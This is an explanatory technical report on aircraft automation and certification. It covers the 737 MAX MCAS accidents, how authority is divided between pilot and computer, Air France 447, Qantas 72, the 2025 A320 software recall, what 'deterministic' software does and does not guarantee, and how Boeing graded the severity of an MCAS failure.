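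McDermid's practical conclusion applies to any function with enough authority to endanger the airplane, whether or not it is called "autonomous". In this account, the central problem is handover, when a person has to take back control from a machine. To do that, a pilot needs knowledge, which comes partly from training, and time, which the design has to provide. McDermid adds the ethical principle that "ought implies can": if safety depends on the pilots overriding MCAS, its designers must make sure that the pilots can do so.

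The pilots could override MCAS by trimming against it or by cutting out the stabilizer motor, as the crew from Denpasar did. This is a good argument against the claim that MCAS had the final say, because nothing in its control law could override the cutout switches. The argument is weaker on handover, because Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and the Lion Air crews had to work out from the airplane's behavior what they were fighting.

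The Ethiopian crew knew more because of the FAA's emergency directive, but they had less time. By the time they cut off the motor, the trim was so far nose-down that this override was no longer enough by itself.

Under the FAA standard from 2003, designers should keep users informed of an automated system's mode, intent and failures. The standard did not govern airliner design, but the original MCAS would have fallen short on all three points, whether or not it counts as autonomous.

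### Limits a pilot can and cannot override

Airbus and Boeing differ on who should have the final say near the edge of the flight envelope. In normal law, an Airbus pilot cannot use the stick to exceed the limits on load factor, bank or angle of attack. Boeing's fly-by-wire airliners, the 777 and 787, have softer limits. If the pilot banks too steeply, for example, the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can keep rolling by pushing harder.

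Boeing holds that the pilot should remain the final authority because designers cannot foresee every emergency. A pilot about to hit a mountain, for example, may accept bending the wing to avoid the crash. Airbus wants that pilot to be able to pull the stick fully back without hesitating, because the computers keep the aircraft within its limits.

A rough calculation shows what they disagree about. An airplane that pulls out of a dive at a steady load factor loses a height of about

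V² × (1 − cos γ) / (g × (n − 1)),

where V is the speed, γ the angle of the dive, g the acceleration of gravity and n the load factor. Take a 30-degree dive at 300 knots. At the Airbus limit of 2.5 g, the airplane loses about 710 feet. Certification rules require the structure to withstand one and a half times its limit load, or 3.75 g in this case, so a pilot free to pull 3.5 g would lose only about 430 feet. But a pilot who is afraid of overdoing it and pulls 1.8 g loses about 1,330 feet.

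Boeing's approach is therefore better for a pilot who knowingly exceeds the limit without harm, and Airbus's is better for one who would otherwise stop well short of it. The second kind of pilot is probably more common, because few airline pilots ever practice pulling to the structural limit. That favors Airbus's hard limit as long as the sensors are right. When they are wrong, as on Lufthansa Flight 1829, a limit that pilots cannot override with the stick becomes dangerous, and the crew has to find another way to remove it.

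MCAS fit poorly with Boeing's philosophy, because it could work only if Boeing disabled the pilot's most instinctive override, pulling back on the column. The redesigned version doesn't restore that override, but pilots can now always control the nose with the column alone.

### Simulating the conflict between pilot and MCAS

In *Analysis and Prevention of MCAS-Induced Crashes*, University of Michigan computer scientists Curran, Kennings and Shin (2024) argue that any fixed rule about whether the pilot or the machine has the final say is a mistake, because either can be wrong. They argue that the original MCAS gave priority to the machine and the redesigned one gives it to the pilot.

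They rebuilt both versions from public descriptions and ran them in JSBSim, an open-source flight simulator, with a scripted pilot. They then falsified the angle-of-attack reading with a jump to a fixed value (as on Ethiopian 302), a constant offset (as on Lion Air 610), or a gradual drift. In most tests the scripted pilot waited five seconds, then wound the trim wheel by hand at 3.5 turns per second. Moving the stabilizer one degree takes 18 turns, so it moved about 0.19 degrees per second.

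With the original law and the five-second delay, the airplane crashed whenever a jump or offset was large enough to trigger MCAS. A faster reaction could save the airplane unless the false reading lasted too long, but the simulated pilot could not recover after a third activation. The airplane survived a steadily growing error if the error grew by less than 1.5 degrees per second. With the redesigned law, the airplane recovered from every error the researchers introduced into a single sensor.

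The results for the original law are too pessimistic to serve as limits for real crews. The Lion Air captain held the airplane through more than 20 activations, and the Denpasar crew landed with a false reading that lasted the whole flight. The simulated pilot could do neither because the model includes only the hand-turned wheel, the least effective tool available against MCAS, and leaves out the electric trim switches, which interrupt it. The paper also wrongly states that the original design had no switch for cutting MCAS off from the stabilizer.

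Curran and colleagues make two criticisms of the redesigned law. One is that its two sensors could be wrong in the same way, and comparing them would then not reveal the error. The frozen vanes at Perpignan and on the Lufthansa flight show that this can happen.

The other is that the new MCAS acts only once per event, so it gives less help to a pilot who is stalling the airplane. In the test, the scripted pilot raised the nose to 50 degrees and began a recovery after a delay. The longest delay the airplane survived was 5.6 seconds with the original law and 3.9 seconds with the new one. This difference in the simulator is real, but it is a weak objection to the redesign, because Boeing added MCAS to give the airplane acceptable handling and nobody certified it to rescue a pilot from a nose-up attitude that airliners never use.

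Their own proposal, SA-MCAS (the letters stand for "semi-autonomous"), decides case by case. It works roughly as follows:

1. Estimate the angle of attack in two ways from other data, once from the airplane's motion through the air and once from a model of its aerodynamics.
2. Keep the estimate only if the two results agree.
3. Compare each vane's reading with the estimate and discard any reading that is too far off.
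4. If a surviving reading indicates a stall, move the stabilizer, and do so again if the stall continues.
5. If no reading survives, do nothing.

If both vanes jammed at 18 degrees while the two estimates were 5 and 5.5, the redesigned MCAS would detect no disagreement between the sensors, but SA-MCAS would reject both. The researchers infer this advantage from the algorithm, since the stress tests they describe put the error in only one sensor. In the stall test, SA-MCAS gave the pilot about as much time as the original control law.

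The proposal checks sensors better than it settles conflicts between pilot and software. None of the five steps examines what the pilot is doing or why. If the data pass the checks and indicate a stall, the software acts, however hard the pilot pulls. The researchers would also let pilots switch SA-MCAS off if its algorithm malfunctions, which returns the final say to the crew but also brings back the problem of handover.

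### Air France Flight 447

On Airbus airplanes, a failure that replaces normal law with alternate law can instantly shift the final say from the computers to the pilots. This happened on June 1, 2009, to an A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The airplane fell from 35,000 feet into the Atlantic within four and a half minutes, killing all 216 passengers and 12 crew members, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

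Ice crystals had blocked the pitot tubes, the probes that measure airspeed. The flight control computers detected the sudden drop in the readings and switched to alternate law, and the autopilot disconnected. Alternate law removed the stall protection, and the stick now moved the roll control surfaces directly. The pilot flying struggled to keep the wings level while pulling the nose up, and the airplane climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and lost speed.

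Apart from a brief alert at the start, the stall warning first sounded 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. Neither pilot mentioned it. The other co-pilot had read out the change to alternate law from the display, but French investigators thought the pilot flying might not have understood what it implied. The warning may have made no sense to that pilot because of a common belief that the airplane could not stall, which is nearly true in normal law.

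The airplane's behavior did little to correct such a belief. On a conventional airplane, a pilot who holds altitude while losing speed has to pull increasingly hard and feels the stall coming. In alternate law the computers hold the load factor, so an A330 without enough thrust can slow down until it stalls without anyone touching the stick. The cockpit displayed the message PROT LOST, although the load factor protection remained, and it displayed no message that the computers had rejected the airspeed readings.

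The stall warning then became misleading. It treats angle-of-attack readings as invalid when all measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, so it stopped while the airplane was deep in the stall. When the pilot flying lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice the pilot responded by pulling back, which stopped the warning.

The two pilots also failed to settle which of them was in control. About a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the other co-pilot announced a takeover and pressed the priority button, which lets one side-stick override the other. The pilot flying immediately took priority back without saying anything.

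The investigators offered confusion about the control law as a possible explanation, and it is only a partial one. The pilot flying may have mistaken the shaking of the stall for the effects of excessive speed. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the main stall warning, and the flight director, a display that shows pilots which way to steer, at times showed a nose-up command. But the crew's training had made them more likely to misunderstand the law. Both co-pilots had practiced stalls only at low altitude, in exercises that concentrated on how the protections work in normal law.

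## What "deterministic" guarantees and what it does not

Engineers call software deterministic when the same inputs and internal state always produce the same outputs. This is a narrower property than people often suggest when they use the word to distinguish flight controls from AI. The computers on Air France 447 followed their programmed rules, yet the pilots could not tell what the airplane would do next.

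### An exact definition

A system is deterministic if it gives the same output whenever its inputs and its internal state are the same. The internal state is whatever the system has stored from earlier, such as a timer, an old reading or the control law in force. If x is the input and s the state, then

output = f(x, s) and next state = g(x, s),

where f and g are fixed functions that involve no chance. The state matters as much as the input. With a sensor stuck on a high reading, the original MCAS did nothing four seconds after the pilot released the trim switch, but moved the stabilizer at five seconds. The reading was the same, but the timer had changed.

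In aviation, "deterministic" can also refer to timing. A computer is deterministic in this sense if it always finishes each round of calculations before a fixed deadline. The deadline matters because a correct elevator command that arrives late can be as harmful as a wrong one.

Deterministic software can still be unpredictable to its users. To predict what MCAS would do, a pilot needed to know its rules, the reading from the sensor it was using and the state of its timer, and the Lion Air crews had none of these. Deterministic software can also be incorrect, meaning that it doesn't do what its specification requires, like a calculator that always answers 5 when someone enters 2 + 2.

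Software is verifiable if someone can show, with a realistic amount of work, that it is correct. Determinism helps because repeating a test with identical inputs gives the same result. But it doesn't guarantee that similar inputs give similar results. A control law with a threshold at 15 degrees may do nothing at 14.9 and move the tail at 15.1, so a test at one angle doesn't show what happens at the other. Safety depends on the sensors, the airplane and the crew as well as the software.

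### A frozen neural network is deterministic too

People who contrast AI with deterministic software may be thinking of chatbots. A chatbot usually picks each word partly at random from those its neural network gives a high probability, so the same question can get different answers. Its developers can turn off that random choice. The network itself multiplies and adds using stored numbers that stay the same from one question to the next.

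In aviation, the FAA's roadmap describes learned AI, which developers train and then freeze, as "fixed and deterministic algorithms". Pham (2024), then the agency's chief technical adviser on AI, told an advisory committee in *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety* that "Learned AI creates deterministic algorithms".

Elsewhere the roadmap refers to "the stochastic nature of AI", which seems to contradict this unless one description refers to training and the other to the installed network. Training usually involves chance, because the network starts with random weights and receives its examples in random order, so two training runs produce different networks. Once engineers fix a network's weights and install it, it is as repeatable as MCAS.

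Ordinary software can also be nondeterministic. If two parts of a program run at the same time and the result depends on which finishes first, the same inputs can produce different outputs, even though people wrote every line.

| | Deterministic | Not deterministic |
|---|---|---|
| Rules written by people | MCAS | A program whose result depends on which of two tasks happens to finish first |
| Rules learned from data | A frozen neural network | A chatbot that picks words partly at random |

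Learning AI, the FAA's other category, is harder to classify as deterministic or not. A network that adjusts its weights in flight can respond differently to the same sensor readings on different days. But the weights are part of its internal state, so the network still meets the definition of determinism if a fixed formula adjusts them. The FAA is mainly concerned that the system changes after approval. The agency points out that nobody can check each new version in advance, so the safety case has to cover the learning process itself.

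A system can therefore be both AI and deterministic, or neither. MCAS is ordinary automation because people wrote its rules. It is also deterministic, but that doesn't show that it is ordinary automation.

### ACAS X, a table that nobody wrote by hand

The collision-avoidance system ACAS X tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The FAA attributes its risk models to machine learning, but its designers, Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, describe a different method in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2012). They modeled how two aircraft might move, with a probability for each possibility, and assigned penalties to collisions and to alerts. A computer then worked out the advice with the lowest expected penalty for each situation.

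The technique, called dynamic programming, works backward from the moment when the aircraft would meet. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and an alert a penalty of 10. In one situation, the risk of collision is 3 percent without an alert and 0.5 percent with one. The expected penalty is 0.03 × 1,000 = 30 without an alert and 10 + 0.005 × 1,000 = 15 with one, so the table entry is "alert", with a penalty of 15.

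One second earlier, there is a 50 percent chance that the other aircraft's movements will lead to the situation above, and otherwise it turns away harmlessly. Waiting has an expected cost of 0.5 × 15 = 7.5, and an alert costs at least 10, so the entry here is "wait". The computer repeats this step for a very large number of combinations of height difference, climb rates and time remaining, and stores the results. In flight, ACAS X estimates the positions and speeds of the two aircraft, looks up the costs and gives the advice with the lowest cost.

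"Optimization" describes this better than "machine learning", because the computer calculated the entries from a model and penalties that people supplied rather than learning them from examples. The FAA's phrase is loose but has some basis. The designers tested the logic on simulated encounters whose statistics came from radar recordings, and dynamic programming is closely related to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from trial and error.

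ACAS X is a borderline case of AI for the same reason. Its table is frozen and the system is deterministic, but a computer calculated the entries, so people didn't "solely" define its rules, to use the EU's word. An engineer can explain any entry by repeating the calculation, but can't point to a reason for it the way they can for a threshold in MCAS. Errors in such a table can be hard to notice. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin and colleagues proved mathematically when a climb or descent order is safe, then found cases in which a development version of ACAS X gave advice that conflicted with their proof.

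### What determinism makes possible

When people write fixed rules, engineers can trace each requirement down to the code. For example, a requirement that the side-stick never command more than 2.5 g leads to a particular limiter in the program. Engineers can also question any code that doesn't trace back to a requirement.

Tests check one case at a time. Static analysis examines the program without running it and can cover every case at once by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose a program divides by the airspeed minus 30 knots, and the airspeed is always between 40 and 400 knots. The divisor is then between 10 and 370, so the program can never divide by zero. If the program subtracted 100 knots instead, the range would be −60 to 300, which includes zero, so the analyzer would raise an alarm.

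The method can raise false alarms. If a program subtracts the airspeed from itself, the result is always zero, but a simple analyzer that tracks only the airspeed's range would report that the result could be anywhere from −360 to 360. Much of the work in building such tools goes into avoiding these alarms without missing real errors.

Airbus flight control software was an early success for static analysis. In 2003 Astrée, an analyzer developed by Patrick Cousot and colleagues in Paris, proved that the A340's primary flight control program was free of run-time errors, such as division by zero or numbers too large for the computer to store. The analysis of the program's 132,000 lines of code took less than an hour and a half.

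Airbus has also used formal proof, in which an engineer states what a piece of code must do and a tool proves mathematically that it always does so. For the 2.5 g limiter, the engineer might state that the output stays between −1.0 and 2.5 for every possible input. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* (Souyris, Wiels, Delmas and Delseny, 2009) reports that Airbus replaced some of its tests of small units of code with such proofs. The company also used static analysis to calculate the longest time a program could take, which addresses whether its timing is deterministic.

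Proof is also possible for some learned systems. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the decision table from a version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, because the networks need far less memory than the table. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues proved that some of these networks always behaved as required in certain situations, and found inputs for which others did not. Although each network had only 300 artificial neurons, some checks did not finish in the time allowed. Freezing a network makes this kind of proof possible, but it is still impractical for a large network.

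All these methods check a program against a written requirement. The 2003 analysis showed that the A340's program would not divide by zero, but it could not show that its method of handling bad sensor data was sound. In 2008, an accident exposed a flaw in that method, which the A340 shared with the A330.

### MCAS: the code obeyed a bad requirement

Nancy Leveson, who studies software safety at MIT, argued in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that most accidents involving software come from flawed requirements, not coding errors. Software can meet its specification exactly and still be unsafe if the specified behavior is dangerous in the airplane as a whole. MCAS fits this description closely, though Leveson wrote it before Boeing built the MAX.

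On Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, the first MCAS command was the specified size, and the second came at the specified time. Checking the code against the specification more carefully would not have prevented either. Engineers could probably have proved formally that MCAS never moves the stabilizer more than 2.5 degrees per activation, and that proof might have reassured people.

Engineers would have exposed the danger if they had tried to prove that the original law met a different requirement, that no single false sensor reading may move the stabilizer so far that the pilots cannot hold the nose up with the column. The proof would have failed quickly, because the law relied on one sensor and had no limit on repeated commands. The redesigned law comes close to meeting this requirement. Determinism helps mostly with verification, which checks code against its specification, and less with validation,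 which checks that the specification itself is right.

A specification that accepts a reading of 74.5 degrees as valid can reasonably be called a software defect. Whatever the label, Boeing had to fix the problem by changing what the software was required to do.

### Qantas Flight 72: a rare pattern of false data

On October 7, 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, was cruising at 37,000 feet when its nose suddenly dropped, then dropped again less than three minutes later. The first drop threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. Of the 315 people on board, at least 119 suffered injuries, including nine of the crew, and 12 people were badly hurt.

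*In-flight upset* (2011), the final report by Australia's accident investigators, the ATSB, traces the drops to how the flight control computers filtered angle-of-attack readings. Two minutes before the first drop, one of the airplane's three air data and inertial reference units began sending brief false values, called spikes, and labeled the false angle-of-attack readings as valid.

The filter worked roughly as follows:

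1. Every 40 milliseconds, compare the three readings with their median, the middle value. If one stays too far from the median for more than a second, reject that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
2. Normally, use the average of readings 1 and 2, and limit how fast the result can change.
3. If reading 1 or 2 moves too far from the median, ignore both and hold the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
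4. When the hold ends, use the current average of readings 1 and 2 once, without comparing it with anything or limiting the change. Then return to step 2.

Step 4 was safe against the faults the designers had in mind. If a reading jumped and stayed wrong, step 1 rejected the unit after one second, before the hold ended, and reading 3 took its place. A single short spike was over before the hold ended. The filter failed if one spike started a hold, another was present when the hold ended, and neither lasted long enough for step 1 to reject the unit.

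Airbus reconstructed the first drop by feeding possible spike patterns into an engineering simulator until the simulated elevator moved like the recorded one. Determinism made this method possible, because the same pattern always produces the same movement. The best match was this sequence:

| Time since first spike began | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Value used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | About 2.3° | About 2.3° | 2.3° |
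| 0 s | First spike | 2.3° | 2.3°, held |
| 1.2 s | 50.6°, second spike | 2.3° | About 26° |
| 1.6 s | Normal again | 2.3° | Falling gradually from 26° |

The value of 26 degrees is the average of 50.6 and 2.3. In response to it, the stall protection added 4 degrees of nose-down elevator, and a function that counters a tendency to pitch up at high speed added another 6. The limit on the rate of change, meant to keep out sudden errors, also slowed the false value's disappearance. For about 1.8 seconds, the captain's stick had no effect on pitch.

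The median of the three readings would have stayed near 2.3 degrees, and the computers used the median for most other measurements. Airbus avoided it for angle of attack because sensor 1 is on the left side of the nose and sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. When the airplane flies slightly sideways, the two right-hand sensors can share an error, and the median would then include that error. Averaging one reading from each side reduced this common problem but made a much rarer one possible.

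Having several computers did not prevent a second drop. After the first drop, the computer's monitor and command channels produced different results, partly because they read the sensors at slightly different moments, and a second computer took over the elevators. That computer used the same filter and commanded the second drop after a more complicated series of at least four spikes.

The ATSB knew of no other case in which this flaw had pitched an airplane down in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. Peer reviews, a safety assessment, tests and simulations in the early 1990s had all missed it. The investigators found that the development process had not fully accounted for frequent spikes from one unit.

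The flaw rarely showed in service, mainly because the fault that exposed it was rare. The type of unit involved had produced such spikes on only three known occasions in 128 million hours of operation. If, for illustration, spikes arrived at random and filled a tenth of the time, about one hold in ten would end during a spike. A test with spikes that frequent would have been easy to run and would probably have revealed the problem within a few dozen holds, but someone had to think of it first.

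Airbus redesigned the filter after the accident. The ATSB concluded that the faulty unit had probably attached the value of one measurement to the label of another, but it could not determine what triggered the error.

### The A320 recall of 2025: corrupted data inside the computer

Determinism also depends on the hardware preserving the program's internal state. A high-energy particle from space can change a bit in a chip from 0 to 1 or the reverse, which engineers call a single event upset. If a computer stores an angle of 4 degrees as 00000100 and a particle flips the second bit from the left, the stored angle becomes 68. The program still follows its rules, but it uses the wrong angle.

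Airbus suspects an upset of this kind on JetBlue Flight 1230, an A320 flying from Cancún to Newark on October 30, 2025. The airplane was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the movement, and the airplane lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries. These figures come from the NTSB's account, reproduced on the independent website NTSB Reports (2025). BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025* says the movement lasted four to five seconds and probably happened as one elevator aileron computer (ELAC) handed over to the other. JetBlue identified ELAC 2 as faulty and replaced it, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*.

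On November 28, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025), its message to airlines, located the weakness in ELAC B hardware running software version L104. Earlier versions on the same hardware were not affected. In the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could overload the airplane's structure. Airlines had to return to version L103+ before the next flight, and EASA and the FAA made the change mandatory the same day.

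According to Airbus (2025), the recall potentially affected about 6,000 airplanes, and fewer than 100 still needed the change by December 1. Industry sources told RNZ (2025) that about two-thirds of the affected jets needed a fairly brief grounding to reload the older software. The FAA estimated that about 550 of the 2,007 airplanes registered in the United States might need the work, which would take three hours of labor per airplane.

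FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* reports that Airbus designed the newer software to add protection against loss of control in flight. Going back to L103+ removed the weakness, but presumably also that protection.

*Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) explains how new software can make old hardware more vulnerable to particles. Airliners generally don't use radiation-hardened chips, because these are bigger, heavier and slower. Error-correcting memory helps, but it doesn't protect bits inside the processor. The main defense is redundancy, with several channels checking one another.

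Software can add further protection. For the A380's landing gear, Daniels and other developers kept three copies of each critical value, one of them with every bit inverted. If a particle changed one copy, the program could detect the difference and restore the value from the others. New software that leaves out such precautions, or adds a calculation that no other channel checks, can create a weakness even if the hardware stays the same.

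Daniels guesses that L104 did both. This is plausible because older software on the same hardware was not affected, and Airbus's preliminary assessment identified a concern with the design of the ELAC software. Neither fact shows which data changed or why the monitor channel did not stop the error in time.

The source of the radiation is also uncertain. SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, an article from Belgium's space weather center, says that no solar particle storm was under way on October 30. The center considers a cosmic ray, a particle from beyond the solar system, more likely. If so, waiting for the Sun to quiet down would not have removed the danger, because cosmic rays arrive all the time. The center also compares the event with Qantas 72, for which the ATSB found too little evidence to decide whether a particle strike was the cause. The article incorrectly reports that the ATSB thought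 a strike extremely unlikely.

EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency order in July 2026. It keeps the ban on L104 in the affected airplanes but allows airlines to install approved versions besides L103+. It doesn't mention radiation, and still describes the ELAC malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor". The NTSB's investigation was still open in May 2026, when Daniels wrote, and the agency had not announced a cause.

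## How the severity of an MCAS failure was graded

Under the US regulation 14 CFR 25.1309, the worse the effect of a failure, the rarer the failure must be, whether or not the system is AI. Boeing graded the severity of an MCAS failure under this rule and concluded that a false activation in ordinary flight would be a moderate problem that pilots could handle within seconds.

### Severity classes and probability targets

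Engineers call the effect of a failure on the airplane and its occupants a failure condition, and give each one a severity class. FAA guidance sets a probability target for each class, and industry standards assign each class a development assurance level, which determines how rigorously engineers must design and check the system.

| Severity class | Typical effect | Most often it may happen | Assurance level |
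|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Once in 1,000 flight hours | D |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, or much smaller safety margins | Once in 100,000 flight hours | C |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few deaths or serious injuries | Once in 10 million flight hours | B |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane | Once in a billion flight hours, and never from a single failure | A |

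If 1,000 airplanes each fly 3,000 hours a year, the fleet flies 3 million hours a year. It could have a particular major failure 30 times a year and still meet the target. A particular hazardous failure could happen about once every three years, and a catastrophic one about once every three centuries.

The figure of one in a billion comes from old accident records. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused roughly a tenth of these accidents, or one every 10 million hours. Authorities wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an airliner might have 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the rate of one in 10 million equally among them, which gave each a limit of one in a billion flight hours.

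When the FAA certified the MAX in 2017, its guidance on the rule dated from 1988. The Joint Authorities Technical Review called it "geriatric" and urged the FAA to adopt changes that an industry working group had recommended in 2001. The FAA rewrote the rule in 2024, and it now lists the three most severe classes and requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe. The NTSB points out that even the older version required manufacturers to design systems and warnings to minimize crew errors.

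### Hazard assessments, fault trees and assurance levels

Grading starts with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers list the ways a function could go wrong and estimate the effect of each, so one function can get several grades. Boeing graded the loss of MCAS as minor, presumably because few pilots would fly in the conditions where they needed it, but it graded an unwanted activation as more severe. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing's internal requirements allowed MCAS to be lost once in 1,000 hours. It questioned whether that was reliable enough for a function that the airplane needed to meet the FAA's handling rules.

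Engineers then use a fault tree to check whether the design meets its target. They start from the failure condition and work down to the faults that could cause it. They add the probabilities of faults that could each cause it alone, and multiply the probabilities of faults that have to occur together.

Suppose that a sensor gives a false high reading once in 200,000 hours, and that a computer issues a false trim command by itself once in 50 million. If the control law relies on one sensor, the probability of a false activation in any hour is

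0.000005 + 0.00000002 = 0.00000502,

or about one in 200,000. This meets the target for a major failure condition, but it is 50 times too frequent for a hazardous one. If the law acts only when two sensors agree, the first term becomes 0.000005 × 0.000005, which is negligible as long as the sensors fail independently. The computer then causes nearly all false activations, at one in 50 million hours. That is good enough for a hazardous failure condition but 20 times too frequent for a catastrophic one. The severity class therefore largely determines whether a design can rely on one sensor.

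Fault trees suit parts that wear out or break. A programming error has no failure rate in this sense, because it is there from the start and has an effect whenever certain inputs trigger it. Manufacturers therefore guard against these errors with stricter development methods. Two industry standards describe these methods: ARP4754A for aircraft and systems, and DO-178C for software.

DO-178C sets 26 objectives for level D software, 62 for level C and 71 for level A. The levels also differ in how thoroughly engineers must test the code. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program at least once. MCAS, for example, first checks that the airplane is in the air, the autopilot is off and the flaps are up. At level B, the tests must also make this combined check come out both true and false. At level A, they must show that each of the three conditions can change the result by itself.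 This takes at least four tests, one with all three conditions met and three that each leave a different one unmet.

Boeing chose to follow ARP4754A on the MAX, but according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, it applied the standard only to the parts of the airplane that had changed. It also kept its assumptions in separate documents from many of the requirements based on them, so an engineer reading an MCAS requirement could not easily see which assumptions about pilots it depended on. Boeing had no clear procedure for checking that those assumptions still held.

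### Major in ordinary flight, hazardous beyond it

Boeing first graded the severity of a false MCAS activation in late 2012, when MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. Pilots tested the failure in a simulator, according to the final report on Lion Air 610, as quoted by the engineering blog satcom.guru. One test was in level flight, within the normal flight envelope (the range of speeds and maneuvers of everyday flying). Another was in a wind-up turn, which gets steadily tighter and takes the airplane into the wider operational flight envelope.

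Boeing graded the failure as major in the normal flight envelope and hazardous in the operational envelope. According to the NTSB, after Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees in 2016, pilots tested the failure again in a simulator, and Boeing decided that the classification had not changed. Boeing did not update the written safety analysis.

The hazardous grade should have caused difficulty for a function that relied on one sensor. By satcom.guru's account, the declared rate of false angle-of-attack readings was one in 100,000 hours, which is 100 times the limit for a hazardous failure condition. Boeing's analysis met the limit by taking credit for how rarely the airplane would be in the operational envelope. It took a probability of 1 in 1,000 from the FAA's flight test guide and combined it with the probability of the failure:

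1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000.

With this credit, MCAS could activate falsely once in 10,000 hours and still meet a target of once in 10 million. The target for a major failure condition was once in 100,000 hours, so the less severe grade had the stricter requirement. The major grade set the limit because the same false reading could also occur in ordinary flight. A single sensor could just about meet that target. Without the credit, Boeing would almost certainly have needed a second sensor.

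The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the flight test guide gives the 1-in-1,000 figure to help engineers choose which handling tests to fly. Using it to show that a system is reliable enough was not standard industry practice.

Multiplying the two probabilities is correct if an accident needs two independent events at the same moment. But a false sensor reading can last for a whole flight. If the 1 in 1,000 is a share of flying time, an airplane spends 3.6 seconds per hour in excursions. If each excursion lasts 10 seconds, an airplane has one about every 2.8 hours. A fault that lasts through a two-hour flight then has about an even chance of coinciding with an excursion.

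The two events may not be independent either, because a false activation can help push the airplane out of the normal envelope. Ethiopian 302 exceeded its maximum operating speed within about a minute and a half of the first MCAS command, although high engine thrust was also responsible.

### Four assumptions and four seconds

Both grades depended on what Boeing expected pilots to do. The NTSB reviewed the safety analysis in 2019 and listed four assumptions, which can be compared with what happened on the accident flights.

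| Boeing's assumption | Accident flights |
|---|---|
| Pilots readily recognize an unwanted command and can counter it with normal control movements, without a special procedure | Pulling back on the column did not stop MCAS |
| Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength | Pilots had to pull with 90 pounds of force or more |
| Pilots retrim at once to relieve the force | The Lion Air captain usually did, but the Lion Air first officer and, at first, the Ethiopian captain trimmed too little |
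| Pilots follow the procedures they have memorized | The Lion Air crew did not use the cutout switches, and the Ethiopian crew used them with the airplane still far out of trim |

The assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models. The third assumption comes almost word for word from the FAA's flight test guide.

The guidance also instructs test pilots to wait before they respond to a simulated malfunction, often one second to recognize it and three more to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that manufacturers seemed to treat this instruction as a prediction of how fast airline pilots would respond. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would move the stabilizer 1.08 degrees in four seconds, and Boeing assumed that pilots could overcome that without difficulty.

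On this assumption, raising the limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees made much less difference than it seems. The original MCAS would have reached its software limit of 0.6 degrees in 2.2 seconds, before the pilot reacted. The new version could run for more than nine seconds, so the pilot's reaction would now limit the movement, to about 1.1 degrees if the pilot responded after four seconds.

Boeing tested the MAX at a still smaller figure, 0.6 degrees out of trim, to show that it was controllable. The relevant rule calls for three seconds of unwanted trim, which Boeing calculated at 0.2 degrees per second, the rate of the pilots' electric trim. Three seconds at MCAS's faster rate would give 0.81 degrees, and one full activation gives more than four times what Boeing tested.

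The panel found no studies that supported the FAA's reaction times. The three-second figure dates from the 1960s, when pilots watched their autopilots constantly. A manufacturer had to justify its recognition time only if it assumed less than one second, so it could use the standard figure without evidence. In FAA studies, general aviation pilots took many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to recognize and respond to malfunctions. Airline pilots in a NASA study also took much longer than the times in the guidance, even for events they were expecting.

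None of the three crews who faced a false MCAS activation stopped the first one within four seconds. According to the NTSB, the first activation lasted nine or ten seconds on each flight, including the one from Denpasar that landed safely. On Ethiopian 302, the captain first used the trim switches about 12 seconds after MCAS began to move the stabilizer.

Boeing also considered repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, since it expected the pilot to retrim fully after each. The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), a report by independent experts who reviewed the redesign, describes a simulator test of this scenario. The pilots needed considerable attention and repeated use of the trim switches to control the airplane's pitch, even though they knew what was wrong. A crew who didn't know would presumably have found it harder.

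This is the weakest of Boeing's judgments, because it could prove wrong even with no new failure if a pilot trimmed back too little each time. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended testing for cases like this one, in which pilots do not respond as the designers assume.

### The alarms missing from the simulator

In Boeing's simulator tests, engineers made the stabilizer move as it would have under MCAS. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column get heavier and saw the nose drop. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to study how pilots responded to the movement, whatever had caused it.

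As a result, the tests left out the stick shaker and the airspeed and altitude warnings that the same bad sensor set off on the actual flights. Each of these warnings has its own procedure, and the crews had to work out which one to start with. The NTSB cited research showing that competing alerts can narrow people's attention and delay their response. It concluded that Boeing had not adequately accounted for this when grading the failure.

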